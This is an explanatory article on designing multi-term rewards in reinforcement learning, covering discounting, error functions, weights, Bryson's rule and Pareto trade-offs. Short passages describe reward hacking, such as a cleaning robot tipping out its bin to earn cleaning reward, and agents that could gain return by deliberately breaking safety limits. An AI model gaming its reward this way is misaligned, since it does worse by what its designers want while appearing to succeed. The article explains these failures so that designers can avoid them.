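# Rewards with several terms in reinforcement learning: targets, weights and misspecification

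## Rewards, returns and objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has brought larger rewards. Engineers use the method to run machinery and to teach robots to walk, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training language models. The reward usually has several parts, because its designer cares about several things. For example, a heating system should keep a room warm, but its owner also wants to limit the bill and the wear on the valves. Someone has to combine these aims into a single number, and the program learns only from that number.

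### Agent, environment and policy

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step the agent has a state, which is the information it holds about the situation. The policy is a rule that turns this state into an action. The environment then changes and returns an observation, which the agent uses to update its state. In heating a room, for example, the state might consist of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the current opening of the radiator valve, and the action might be a new valve opening, chosen every 15 minutes.

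Control engineers study the same setup, but they call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and they minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) equate a reward with a negative cost. This equivalence explains why so many rewards for control tasks contain minus signs.

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent has no such answers, and its own actions also determine what data it sees next, a difficulty that Bista (2026) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state may never discover that another works better. Many policies therefore assign probabilities to actions instead of fixing one, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives while it learns.

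An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a game, a drone's flight until its battery is empty, or a simulated day of heating. Some tasks, like cooling a data centre, have no natural end, so the agent acts indefinitely.

### From rewards to returns

A reward arrives at every step, and an agent that always took the largest next reward would often do badly. Bista's example is a drone that serves mobile phone users from the air. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the most at this moment, but with a low battery the drone should leave and recharge, at a loss now and a gain later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

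G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Chance affects what happens in most environments, so the same policy can produce many different runs. The training objective is the average return over all of them, the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

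where π is the policy and E stands for the average over the runs that π could produce. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest J.

Murphy gives the discount factor two roles. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84. Discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, so the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, an agent with γ = 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead. A heating controller that acts every quarter of an hour with γ = 0.99 looks about 25 hours ahead.

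The choice of discount factor matters a good deal for slow systems. Shutting a radiator valve saves energy at once, but the room takes hours to cool. With γ = 0, the agent would count only the reward at the current step, so it would shut the valve, keep it shut a quarter of an hour later for the same reason, and let the room go cold. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practitioners often keep a discount factor even when episodes end. The discount factor is as much a part of the task specification as the reward is, although it does not appear in the reward function.

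### One number from several terms

Many rewards for control tasks have this form, or a close relative of it:

r = −(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

Each d measures how far one quantity is from its target, and each w is a weight that sets how much that deviation counts. The product of each weight and its deviation is a term of the reward. The highest possible reward is zero, which occurs when every deviation is zero. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also use a weighted sum of measured quantities, and they point out that only the proportions between the weights matter. Doubling all the weights doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged.

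Take a room that should stay at 22 degrees, with little energy and few valve movements. Every quarter of an hour the agent receives

r = −(w₁ × |T − 22| + w₂ × E + w₃ × M)

where T is the temperature, E is the energy used in that quarter of an hour in kilowatt-hours, and M is 1 if the valve moved and 0 if it did not. In words: the agent loses w₁ points for every degree by which the room misses 22, in either direction, w₂ points for every kilowatt-hour, and w₃ points whenever the valve moves. (The plain distance |T − 22| is one of several possible shapes for the first term.)

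To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the unheated room settles at 18 degrees and each degree above this takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours per quarter-hour. We set w₁ to 1 and w₃ to 0.1, and compare two values for the energy weight.

| Way of running the room | Temperature | Energy (kWh) | Valve moved | Reward if w₂ = 2 | Reward if w₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the target | 22 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.9 | −8.1 |
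| Heat a little | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | −2.4 | −6.0 |
| Leave the heating off | 18 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

With the lower energy weight, holding the target is the best of the three options. The higher weight reverses the order, so the agent does best by leaving the heating off. Both rewards have the same three terms and the same target of 22 degrees, so the list of terms alone doesn't show which reward would produce a warm room.

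Only the first of the three terms has a natural target. The energy term is zero when the heating is off, and the valve term is zero when the valve never moves, but the owner wants only to reduce energy use and wear, other things being equal. A target of zero is a convenient way to express that preference. The reward can therefore be zero only on days when the room stays at 22 degrees without heating.

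### The reward after training

A finished controller normally does not check its reward while it works. A policy has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and in Murphy's general model the action depends on the state and these parameters. The learning algorithm uses the reward only to update the parameters. Once training is over and the engineers freeze the parameters, the controller on the wall reads temperatures and sets the valve, and the reward no longer needs to exist.

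A reward can use quantities that are available only in a simulator, because the deployed controller never has to measure them. But if electricity becomes more expensive, raising w₂ in the training code doesn't affect a controller that is already installed until someone retrains it.

Some agents, however, keep learning after deployment and so still need a reward. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns such agents, leaves open whether the reward function sits inside the agent or its output arrives with each observation. A controller that plans by simulating possible futures before each action also needs a reward to compare them. And a policy can take the goal as one of its inputs, so an occupant could turn the room down to 19 degrees without retraining. The weights used in training would still determine the relative importance of warmth and energy.

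### Objective, reward and metric

The designer's goal, the reward used in training and the metric used to judge the result are easy to confuse. In the heated room, the designer wants comfortable people, a tolerable bill and equipment that lasts. The reward is the three-term formula. The metric might be the share of working hours within half a degree of 22, or the number of complaints over a winter.

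In recent work on automating reward design, *RDA* (2026) distinguishes an instruction that describes the intended behaviour, a reward function that a learning algorithm uses to produce a policy, and a score that compares the policy's behaviour with the instruction. The designer looks for the reward whose resulting policy scores highest. *MLREF* (2026) defines the problem in much the same way, but adds that the choice of reward "entirely determines" the learned behaviour. This overstates the reward's role, because in the paper's own definition the policy also depends on the environment and the learning algorithm, so the same reward can produce different policies.

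A high return therefore proves only that the agent has become good at earning the reward. Bista gives the example of a communications network whose reward adds up the volume of data delivered and subtracts delay and energy use. If the weight on volume is too large, the average reward can rise while the slowest deliveries become slower than the customers' contracts allow. Bista advises reporting delay, lost data, energy use and breaches of limits separately from the reward. Knox and colleagues would prefer the return to equal the main metric where possible, apart from terms that only speed up learning. The two recommendations are compatible, because even a return that matches the main metric is a single total, which can hide a poor result on one component.

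The metric is also distinct from the objective. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), three reinforcement learning researchers and two industry practitioners proposed definitions of the "true objective" for each test environment, followed by three rounds of rating until at least 80 per cent agreed. In a commercial setting, for example, the definition might be the share of visitors who buy rather than the share who click. The share who buy is surely the better measure, but it is still a measurement that five people settled on. Knox and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had found no research on how to measure how well a return matches the interests of the people affected. Designers mostly judge this by what the trained agent does.

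### Proxy rewards and how they fail

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer's preferences as a true reward that is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a written or learned approximation, called the proxy reward. The proxy reward is misspecified if it differs from what the designer wants in a way that matters for behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gains proxy reward while doing worse by what the designer wants.

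CeSIA's *Specification Gaming*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, illustrates all of these with a hypothetical cleaning robot. The designer wants a clean house and rewards the robot for reducing mess. The amount of mess removed is the proxy, and it is misspecified because it rewards the act of cleaning rather than the state of the house. A robot that tips out the bin so that it can clean up again is hacking the reward. CeSIA adds that even a correctly specified reward can be hacked if the code that computes it has a bug.

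A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out. According to Knox and colleagues, driving involves progress towards the destination, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to identify each of these, find a way to measure it, and combine the measurements into one number. Anything the designer leaves out has no influence on training, so the agent can sacrifice it without losing reward.

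### Setpoints and open-ended objectives

A setpoint is a target value at which a measured quantity should stay, such as 22 degrees for the room. A thermometer shows how far the room is above or below it. Going past the setpoint doesn't help, since 23 degrees is as bad as 21. Murphy describes the simplest version of a reward for reaching a target, which is 1 when the agent reaches a specified goal state and 0 otherwise, and a more informative version based on how closely the current state resembles the goal.

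An open-ended objective, such as "maximize happiness", has no measurable value at which it counts as met. Shi and Knox, who give this example, observe that a designer cannot reward such an aim as it stands. Their procedure replaces it with measurable quantities. For example, they suggest a satisfaction score for the discomfort of a car's passengers. They assume that suitable quantities exist for every aim, and advise reconsidering the aim if none does. The assumption is harmless for trip time, because seconds measure what the passenger means by time. But a satisfaction score can rise without the ride becoming more comfortable, and the agent earns reward for anything that raises it. The score also has no value at which the agent should stop.

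A quantity can be easy to measure and still have no setpoint. A meter records the room's energy use to several decimal places, but no reading marks the point where the goal is met. The designer can choose a setpoint, such as a budget of 20 kilowatt-hours a day below which the energy term is zero, but that figure is a judgement and could as well have been 15. A reward with a setpoint can also be misspecified. If the thermometer hangs above the radiator, the agent will hold the thermometer at 22 degrees and leave the desks cold. However, anyone can find this fault by taking a second thermometer to a desk.

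## Measuring deviation from a target

If an agent's target is to keep a room at 22 degrees, the designer has to decide how much to penalize each deviation from that temperature. Missing the target by two degrees could be twice as bad as missing it by one, four times as bad, or no worse at all. The choice affects how closely a trained agent tracks the target and how easily it learns to do so. Control engineers faced the same choice long before reinforcement learning, and most of them chose to penalize the square of the error.

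### The linear quadratic regulator

Optimal control is the branch of engineering that looks for the control actions with the lowest total cost, usually given a model of the plant. Its standard problem is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the controller pays at every step

cost = x'Qx + u'Ru

Here x is the list of deviations from target, u is the list of control inputs, such as the power of each heater, and the matrices Q and R hold the weights. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number. If Q and R are zero off their diagonals, the cost is a weighted sum of squares. "Linear" refers to the plant, whose next state is a fixed linear combination of the current state and the inputs.

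The simplest case has one deviation and one input, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and cost qx² + ru²

The controller could remove the whole deviation in one step by choosing u = −x, but large inputs are expensive, so it may do better to spread the correction out. To find the best compromise, suppose that the lowest possible total cost from a deviation x onwards is Px², for some number P. The controller should then choose u to minimise ru² + P(x + u)², which is the price of this input plus the price of everything that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

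u = −Kx, with K = P/(r + P)

Substituting this rule back into the total cost gives P² = qP + qr, whose positive solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

This is the one-dimensional form of the Riccati equation. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (Kang and You, 2026) states the equation for any number of deviations and inputs.

With q = r = 1, P is 1.618 and the gain K is 0.618, so the controller removes about 62 per cent of the remaining deviation at each step. Raising r to 10 penalizes effort more heavily and lowers the gain to 0.270. Starting from a deviation of 4, the first controller is about 0.22 from the target after three steps, while the second is 1.56 away. Multiplying both weights by ten also multiplies P by ten but leaves K unchanged.

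The target can be nonzero. Kang and You use the fact that the best feedback gain does not depend on the reference (the value or path to follow). In the scalar example, the controller for a target z is u = −K(x − z), with the same K for every z.

The square is popular largely because of this tractability. Its derivative is linear, so the best controller for a linear plant with unlimited inputs is a linear rule that an engineer can calculate in advance. Random disturbances that average to zero do not change the rule's gains. Some plants have limited inputs, such as a room heated by a radiator that cannot cool it. A reinforcement learning agent does not need a linear plant or unlimited inputs, because it learns from sampled rewards instead of solving an equation, so its designer can use other functions of the error.

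### A catalogue of error functions

The slope of each function is the useful property to compare, because it measures how much reward an agent gains by reducing its error slightly. A steep slope gives the agent a strong incentive to move towards the target. In the table, e is the size of the error in degrees, and the widths are arbitrary choices that put the functions on a similar scale.

| Function | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 4 | Pull far from the target | Pull near the target | Bounded? |
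|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error: −e | −0.20 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 | Constant | The same constant | No |
| Squared error: −e² | −0.04 | −1.00 | −4.00 | −16.00 | Grows with the error | Fades to zero | No |
| All-or-nothing: 1 if e ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | None | Only at the edge | Yes |
| Dead band: 0 if e ≤ 0.5, otherwise −(e − 0.5) | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −3.50 | Constant | None inside the band | No |
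| Exponential: exp(−e) | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | Weak | Strongest at the target | Yes |
| Gaussian: exp(−e²) | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Almost none | Fades to zero | Yes |
| Lorentzian: 1/(1 + e²) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Weak, but fades slowly | Fades to zero | Yes |
| Clipped sigmoid: good = 0.5, bad = 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Weak | Strongest just outside "good", none inside | Yes |

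The choice between absolute and squared error, the first two rows, can change the outcome completely when the reward has another term. Squared error tends to produce a compromise between the terms, while absolute error tends to produce all or nothing. In the heated room with the higher energy weight, each extra degree adds 2 points to the energy penalty. It reduces the absolute error penalty by only 1 point, which is why the agent left the heating off. Squared error falls by 7 points for the first degree, from 18 to 19, and by only 1 point for the last, from 21 to 22, so the best temperature is 21 degrees if valve movements are ignored. With the lower energy weight, the best temperature is 21.9 degrees under squared error and 22 under absolute error.

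Bounded functions limit the effect of a single large error. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trains language models to predict how long transit disruptions will last, which varies widely. According to the paper, raw absolute or squared errors can make training collapse because a few huge misses dominate the updates. It uses two bounded rewards instead. One gives 1 for a prediction within a tolerance δ and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 − (e/δ)^α for an error e within the tolerance, so closer predictions earn more.

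The tolerance function in *dm_control* (2020), a package of simulated control tasks, provides several of the table's shapes. It returns 1 inside a chosen interval and, by default, 0 outside it. The designer can add a margin over which the reward declines smoothly. Some of the available declines reach zero at the end of the margin, while others only approach it, so moving closer to the interval slightly increases the reward even from far away.

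The clipped sigmoid lets an engineer specify two errors in physical units, one good enough for full reward and one that counts as bad. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which concerns an experimental fusion machine, the formula is

f(e) = 2/(1 + 19^y), capped at 1, with y = (e − good)/(bad − good)

The scaled error y is 0 at the good value, where the reward f is 1, and rises to 1 at the bad value, where f is 0.1. The experiments set good to 0 and bad to 8 centimetres, so an error of 1 centimetre earns a reward of 0.82. With good set to 0, the reward has no flat region and falls most steeply at the target. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) notes that a looser bad value makes reward easier to find but precision harder to learn.

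### Choosing a width

All the bounded functions have a width, and a poorly chosen width leaves the agent with little to learn from. With a narrow Gaussian, an agent that starts far from the target gets almost no sign of which direction is better. *DTC* (2023) describes this in a legged robot that follows a planned path. Early in training, the robot is far from the middle and end of the path, so those parts contribute little to the slope of the reward, and the policy learns the beginning first. According to the paper, with a linear penalty, training would have worked on the whole path at once.

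Adding functions of different widths is a simple remedy. For a robot arm following a moving target, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reward that sums three Gaussians of the distance d:

0.6 exp(−½(d/2)²) + 0.3 exp(−½(d/5)²) + 0.1 exp(−½(d/15)²)

with d in centimetres. At 10 centimetres the narrowest Gaussian contributes about two millionths, but the sum is 0.12, nearly all of it from the two wider ones. At 2 centimetres, the threshold for success, the sum is 0.74. The arm gets some guidance from far away and still has a strong reason to close the last few centimetres.

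When one reward covers several quantities, each needs its own error scale. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) rewards an aircraft controller with a term of the form k₁exp(−k₂e) for each of nine errors, where e is the absolute error. The decay rate k₂ is 5.0 for the aircraft's attitude angles and 0.37 for its position, so the attitude reward halves at an error of 0.14 and the position reward at 1.9, in the paper's units. One stated aim is to avoid punishing small deviations, but this function is an odd choice for that because it falls fastest right at the target. A Gaussian or a dead band would fit the aim better.

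In *Reinforcement learning for efficient and robust multi-setpoint and multi-trajectory tracking in bioprocesses*, Espinel-Ríos, Avalos and colleagues (2025) write the Lorentzian reward as β/(β + e²). The parameter β sets its width, because the reward falls to half its maximum when the squared error e² equals β. They simulated two strains of bacteria whose growth a controller regulates with coloured light, and tried β = 3, 9 and 27. The best results came from 9 and 27, which halve the reward at errors of 3 and 5.2 grams per litre. The setpoints were only between 1 and 6 grams per litre, so these rewards stay fairly high even when the error is large relative to the setpoint. The researchers attribute the advantage to gentler slopes and steadier updates. Their reward also outperformed a squared-error benchmark, but it multiplied the two strains' terms instead of adding them, so the comparison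 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's shape.

### Comparisons in training

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a collection of simulated chemical processes, compared three shapes on one task. The agent had to hold the concentration of a chemical in a stirred tank at its setpoint. They trained one agent on each reward for 15,000 steps, with the same algorithm and its default settings:

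- Negative absolute error gave a consistent signal at every distance, and the agent tracked the setpoint well.
- Negative squared error led to slower learning close to the setpoint.
- An all-or-nothing reward paid 1 when the squared error was below 0.003. The agent rarely earned anything early on, and had no reason to improve once inside the threshold.

The reward formulas here follow the paper's verbal descriptions because the printed formula for the second reward lacks its square, and the third has a stray minus sign that would give the agent a reward of 1 whatever the error. One agent per reward is weak evidence for a ranking, although the slopes in the table predict the same pattern.

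Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) give firmer evidence about squared terms in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*. They trained a simulated car to keep a set gap behind another car moving at constant speed. The car settled 0.27 metres from the correct gap with squared terms, compared with 0.0029 metres with absolute terms. A conventional optimiser minimising the same squared cost got within a millionth of a metre. The best policy under that cost therefore had practically no lasting error, but the learning algorithm failed to find it.

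In the reward formula, the gap term is one third of (e/15)², where e is the error in metres. A lasting error of 0.27 metres therefore adds a penalty of about 0.0001 points per step, or 0.065 points over a run of 600 steps, out of a total penalty of about 9. With the absolute error in place of the square, the same error adds 3.6 points out of about 20, which is much easier for a learning algorithm to detect.

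The absolute-error reward made the car's acceleration change abruptly, so Wang and colleagues kept the squared error and added a penalty on accumulated error, much as industrial controllers do. One version accumulates error only after step 125, when the car should have settled, and the other gives later errors more weight. The two versions reduced the final error to 0.0073 and 0.0092 metres respectively, without large jumps in acceleration.

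A coarse reward can work better than a continuous one. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) compares several rewards for adjusting the beams that one of CERN's older accelerators prepares for the Large Hadron Collider, and reports that a stepwise reward found the optimum faster than comparable continuous ones. At each step, the agent receives a fixed penalty that depends on which band it is in, with smaller penalties in bands closer to the target. Reaching the target earns 100 points and ends the episode. The bands give the agent direction as it approaches the target, unlike PC-Gym's all-or-nothing reward, which gave none outside its threshold. CERN's engineers had to tune the number of bands, their thresholds and their values by trial.

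A squared cost heavily penalizes even one very bad step, while a Gaussian reward can lose at most 1 point per step. Gaussian rewards therefore tolerate temporary deviations, but they also let an agent neglect one term and collect the others. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) compares squared costs with the matching Gaussian rewards on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. In its tests, a search for the best sequence of pushes made slower progress with the Gaussian rewards.

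### Constants and early endings

The exponential functions in the table give rewards between 0 and 1, while the rewards based on absolute and squared error are never positive. If every episode has the same length, this difference in sign alone doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding 1 to the reward at each step of a 100-step episode adds 100 to every policy's undiscounted return, so their ranking stays the same.

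The argument fails if the agent's actions can end the episode early. A policy that survives for 100 steps collects the constant 100 times, while one that fails on the first step collects it at most once. Ending the episode is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero on every later step. Zero is the best reward if all the others are negative and the worst if they are all positive.

*Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolbox for simulated motors that offers rewards based on weighted sums of absolute or squared errors. Each reward has an unshifted version, with a maximum of 0, and a shifted version that adds 1, so that perfect tracking earns 1. An episode ends if the motor exceeds a safety limit, such as a maximum current, because a real motor would have to stop.

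Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. A constant reward of c per step is then worth c/(1 − 0.99), or 100c, in a long run. At the start of training, the average error in the toolbox's example was 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the motor's limit. After training it was 0.063 over 100 test runs. The returns for absolute error are as follows:

| Course of action | Unshifted reward, −e | Shifted reward, 1 − e |
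|---|---|---|
| Keep running with average error 0.25 | −25 | 75 |
| Keep running with average error 0.063 | −6.3 | 93.7 |
| Break a limit at once, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Break a limit at once, penalty of 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Break a limit at once, penalty of 100 | −100 | −100 |

Under the unshifted reward, breaking a limit immediately gives a higher return than running the motor, even with a penalty of 1, unless the average error stays below 0.01. The conventional controller that Traue and colleagues used for comparison averaged 0.032, so it too would get a higher return by breaking the safety limit at once. Under the shifted reward, running the motor gives a far higher return than breaking a limit, and no penalty is necessary.

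For users who want negative rewards, the toolbox offers a failure penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example. This equals the total discounted penalty for making the worst possible error at every step forever, so no agent can gain by failing on purpose. The γ in the penalty has to match the agent's discount factor. If the agent used 0.999 and the penalty was still calculated with 0.99, the agent could gain by failing, because failing would reduce its return by 100 while running with a constant error of 0.25 would reduce it by 250.

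Removing the incentive to fail does not teach an agent to avoid failure. The example agents that Traue and colleagues trained on the shifted reward still broke limits about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The researchers suggest that good control brings the current close to its maximum, where the random variation added for exploration is enough to push it over.

Hämäläinen and colleagues found the same problem in their pendulum task. When they ended each run as soon as the pendulum tilted too far, minimising cost produced a false optimum in which the controller pushed the pendulum past the limit to avoid further cost. A bonus for every step survived, or a penalty for ending the run, reduced the problem. They still recommend ending runs early, combined with positive rewards, because it also prevents the agent from settling for letting the pendulum hang down, which requires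 no effort.

Positive rewards cause the opposite problem when the episode ends in success. An agent that gets up to 1 point per step for being near a landing pad can receive less total reward if it lands, because landing ends the episode. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) therefore uses negative rewards for its landing task. *DERAIL* (2020) reduces both cases to an environment with three states, in which the agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. The agent should keep alternating if the reward per step is 1 and end the episode if it is -1.

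*DERAIL* uses this pair of tasks to expose algorithms that favour one answer whatever the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found such a bias in agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. When the learned rewards were all positive, the agents failed the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. All-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task where episodes could end in several ways, they led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate.

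Adding a constant to the reward can therefore change the best policy. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) recognises the bias from early endings, but says that adding an offset leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true for episodes with a fixed length, but in the motor example, adding 1 to the reward at every step changes the best policy from immediate failure to normal operation.

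## What a weighted sum says about priorities

The shape of a term determines how fast its penalty grows with the error, and the weights determine which term the agent favors when terms conflict. In the heated room, if the temperature weight w₁ is 1 and the energy weight w₂ is 2, using a kilowatt-hour lowers the reward as much as being two degrees off target for a quarter of an hour. The ratio of the weights is therefore an exchange rate between energy and temperature error. The agent will accept up to two extra degrees of error for a quarter of an hour to save one kilowatt-hour.

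### Weights as exchange rates

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. Each weight is the market price per kilo of one mineral, and the weighted sum is the total value of the mine's output. Few designers have market prices to use as weights, but every weighted sum determines how much of one term makes up for a loss in another.

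The agent's behaviour also depends on how much warmth it gets from each unit of energy. In the room, each degree of warmth takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours per quarter-hour, so a kilowatt-hour keeps the room one degree warmer for ten quarter-hours. If valve movements are ignored, the agent heats the room to 22 degrees whenever w₂/w₁ is below 10 and leaves the heating off whenever it is above 10. Raising the energy weight from 4 to 8 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 8 to 16 turns the heating off. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that doubling the weight on a power system's output need not double the output.

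With absolute error, the exchange rate between degrees and energy is the same at every temperature, but with squared error it changes as the room warms up. With squared error and an energy weight of 20, the agent would use up to 0.35 kilowatt-hours to heat the room from 18 to 19 degrees, but only 0.05 to heat it from 21 to 22, which is half the energy needed.

### Units, scale and timing

Equal coefficients rarely mean equal importance, because a coefficient multiplies a number whose size depends on its unit. In *Gain Scheduled PI controller design using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and Detroja (2024) trained agents to tune a PI controller, a standard industrial controller that responds to current and accumulated error. One of their rewards subtracts the overshoot (how far the response goes past the setpoint) and the accumulated absolute error, each with a coefficient of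 1. They trained three controllers for different aims and reported each one's overshoot in per cent. The last two columns below show the reward this formula gives each controller, first with overshoot in per cent and then as a fraction.

| Controller trained for | Overshoot | Accumulated error | Penalty, overshoot in per cent | Penalty, overshoot as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast initial response | 36.3% | 34.2 | 70.5 | 34.6 |
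| Low overshoot | 9.9% | 22.0 | 31.9 | 22.1 |
| Fast settling | 18.3% | 19.7 | 38.0 | 19.9 |

The controller trained for low overshoot scores best of the three when overshoot is measured in per cent. If overshoot is instead measured as a fraction and both coefficients stay the same, it adds little to the weighted sum, and the controller trained for fast settling scores best.

Coefficients are easier to interpret when all terms are on the same scale. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models that search for documents before answering a question. Its reward adds a score for the answer to 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents, and both scores run from 0 to 1. The search bonus is therefore at most 0.25, and a fully correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one. But a slightly worse answer can earn more than a perfect one if it follows a better search. An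 answer that scores 0.8 after a perfect search earns 1.05, while a perfect answer with no useful search earns 1.00.

A term's influence also depends on how much it varies between the options. The training method in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* compares five attempts at the same question. If all five answers score the same, the search bonus alone determines which attempts rank higher, however small its coefficient.

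How often the agent receives a reward also matters. Suppose the heating controller acts every 5 minutes instead of every 15, with the same reward formula. The agent now incurs the penalty for each degree of error three times as often, but the day's energy use stays the same, and so does the total energy penalty. This triples the effective weight on warmth. The break-even value of w₂/w₁ rises from 10 to 30, so an agent with an energy weight of 20, which used to leave the heating off, now heats the room.

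Discounting reduces the effective weight of anything that comes late. Suppose a constant error of one degree is penalized by one point at every 15-minute step, for a total of 96 points over a day. A single 50-point penalty at the end of the day, perhaps for a complaint, is about half as large. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the error penalties total about 62 points when valued at the start of the day, and the complaint penalty is about 19, less than a third as much.

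### Bryson's rule

Control engineers have a rule of thumb for choosing weights when the terms have different units. Bryson's rule, which takes its name from the American engineer Arthur Bryson, applies to squared terms:

weight = 1/(largest acceptable deviation)²

Each term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches the largest acceptable value. For a heated room, the designer might choose these limits:

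| Quantity | Largest acceptable value | Weight | Penalty at half the limit | Penalty at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error | 0.5 degrees | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Heater power | 2 kilowatts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Change in valve opening | 10 percentage points | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |

The largest weight is 400 times the smallest, although all three quantities count equally at their limits. The choice of unit no longer matters. If the heater's power is measured in watts, its limit is 2,000 and its weight is one four-millionth, so the same power gets the same penalty.

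The designer still has to use judgement, but to choose physical limits rather than abstract coefficients. These limits imply that an error of half a degree is as bad as running the heater at 2 kilowatts. A designer who disagrees can change a limit, and halving it quadruples the weight on that term.

Bryson's rule doesn't enforce the limits. In the one-dimensional regulator, suppose the largest acceptable deviation is 2 and the largest acceptable input is 1. The rule gives q = 0.25 and r = 1, and the controller then removes 39 per cent of the deviation at each step. Its first input is 0.78 from a deviation of 2, which is acceptable, but 1.56 from a deviation of 4, which is over the limit.

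### A compromise that no weights select

Some preferences do not correspond to any set of weights. Suppose a mining company can send its equipment to one of three sites. The first yields only 10 tonnes of copper, the second only 10 tonnes of zinc, and the third 4 tonnes of each. The owner prefers the third site because it provides something for both copper and zinc customers. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar choice without numbers.

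Suppose one mining site yields 10 tonnes of copper, another yields 10 tonnes of zinc, and a mixed site yields 4 tonnes of each. With weight w on copper and 1 − w on zinc, the copper site scores 10w, the zinc site scores 10(1 − w), and the mixed site scores 4 whatever the weights. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so one of the single-metal sites always scores at least 5, and the mixed site never scores highest. If the mixed site yielded 6 tonnes of each metal, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

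One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three sites are on the front, because moving from any one to another gains some of one metal and loses some of the other. But on a graph of copper against zinc, the mixed site lies below the straight line between the other two. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting favours a policy in such a concave part of the front.

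The company could also toss a coin to choose between the copper site and the zinc site. On average it would get 5 tonnes of each metal, more than the mixed site yields, so the mixed site is no longer on the front once policies can be random. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) cites a proof that randomised policies make the set of achievable averages convex. The set then contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the front has no hollows. According to *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), a designer can then build every Pareto-optimal policy from policies that are each optimal for some choice of weights.

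Even so, no choice of weights makes the coin toss the single best option. With equal weights it scores 5, but so do the copper site and the zinc site, so training on this reward does not favor the balanced choice.

### Balance on average or every time

After one coin toss, the company has 10 tonnes of one metal and none of the other. That is acceptable if the owner wants balance on average, but not if the owner wants it every time. Hayes and colleagues define a criterion for each preference. Let G be the list of returns from one episode, one per objective, and let u be a utility function, which turns that list into a single number.

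- Scalarised expected returns: u(E[G]). Average over many episodes first, then apply the utility function.
- Expected scalarised returns: E[u(G)]. Apply the utility function to each episode, then average.

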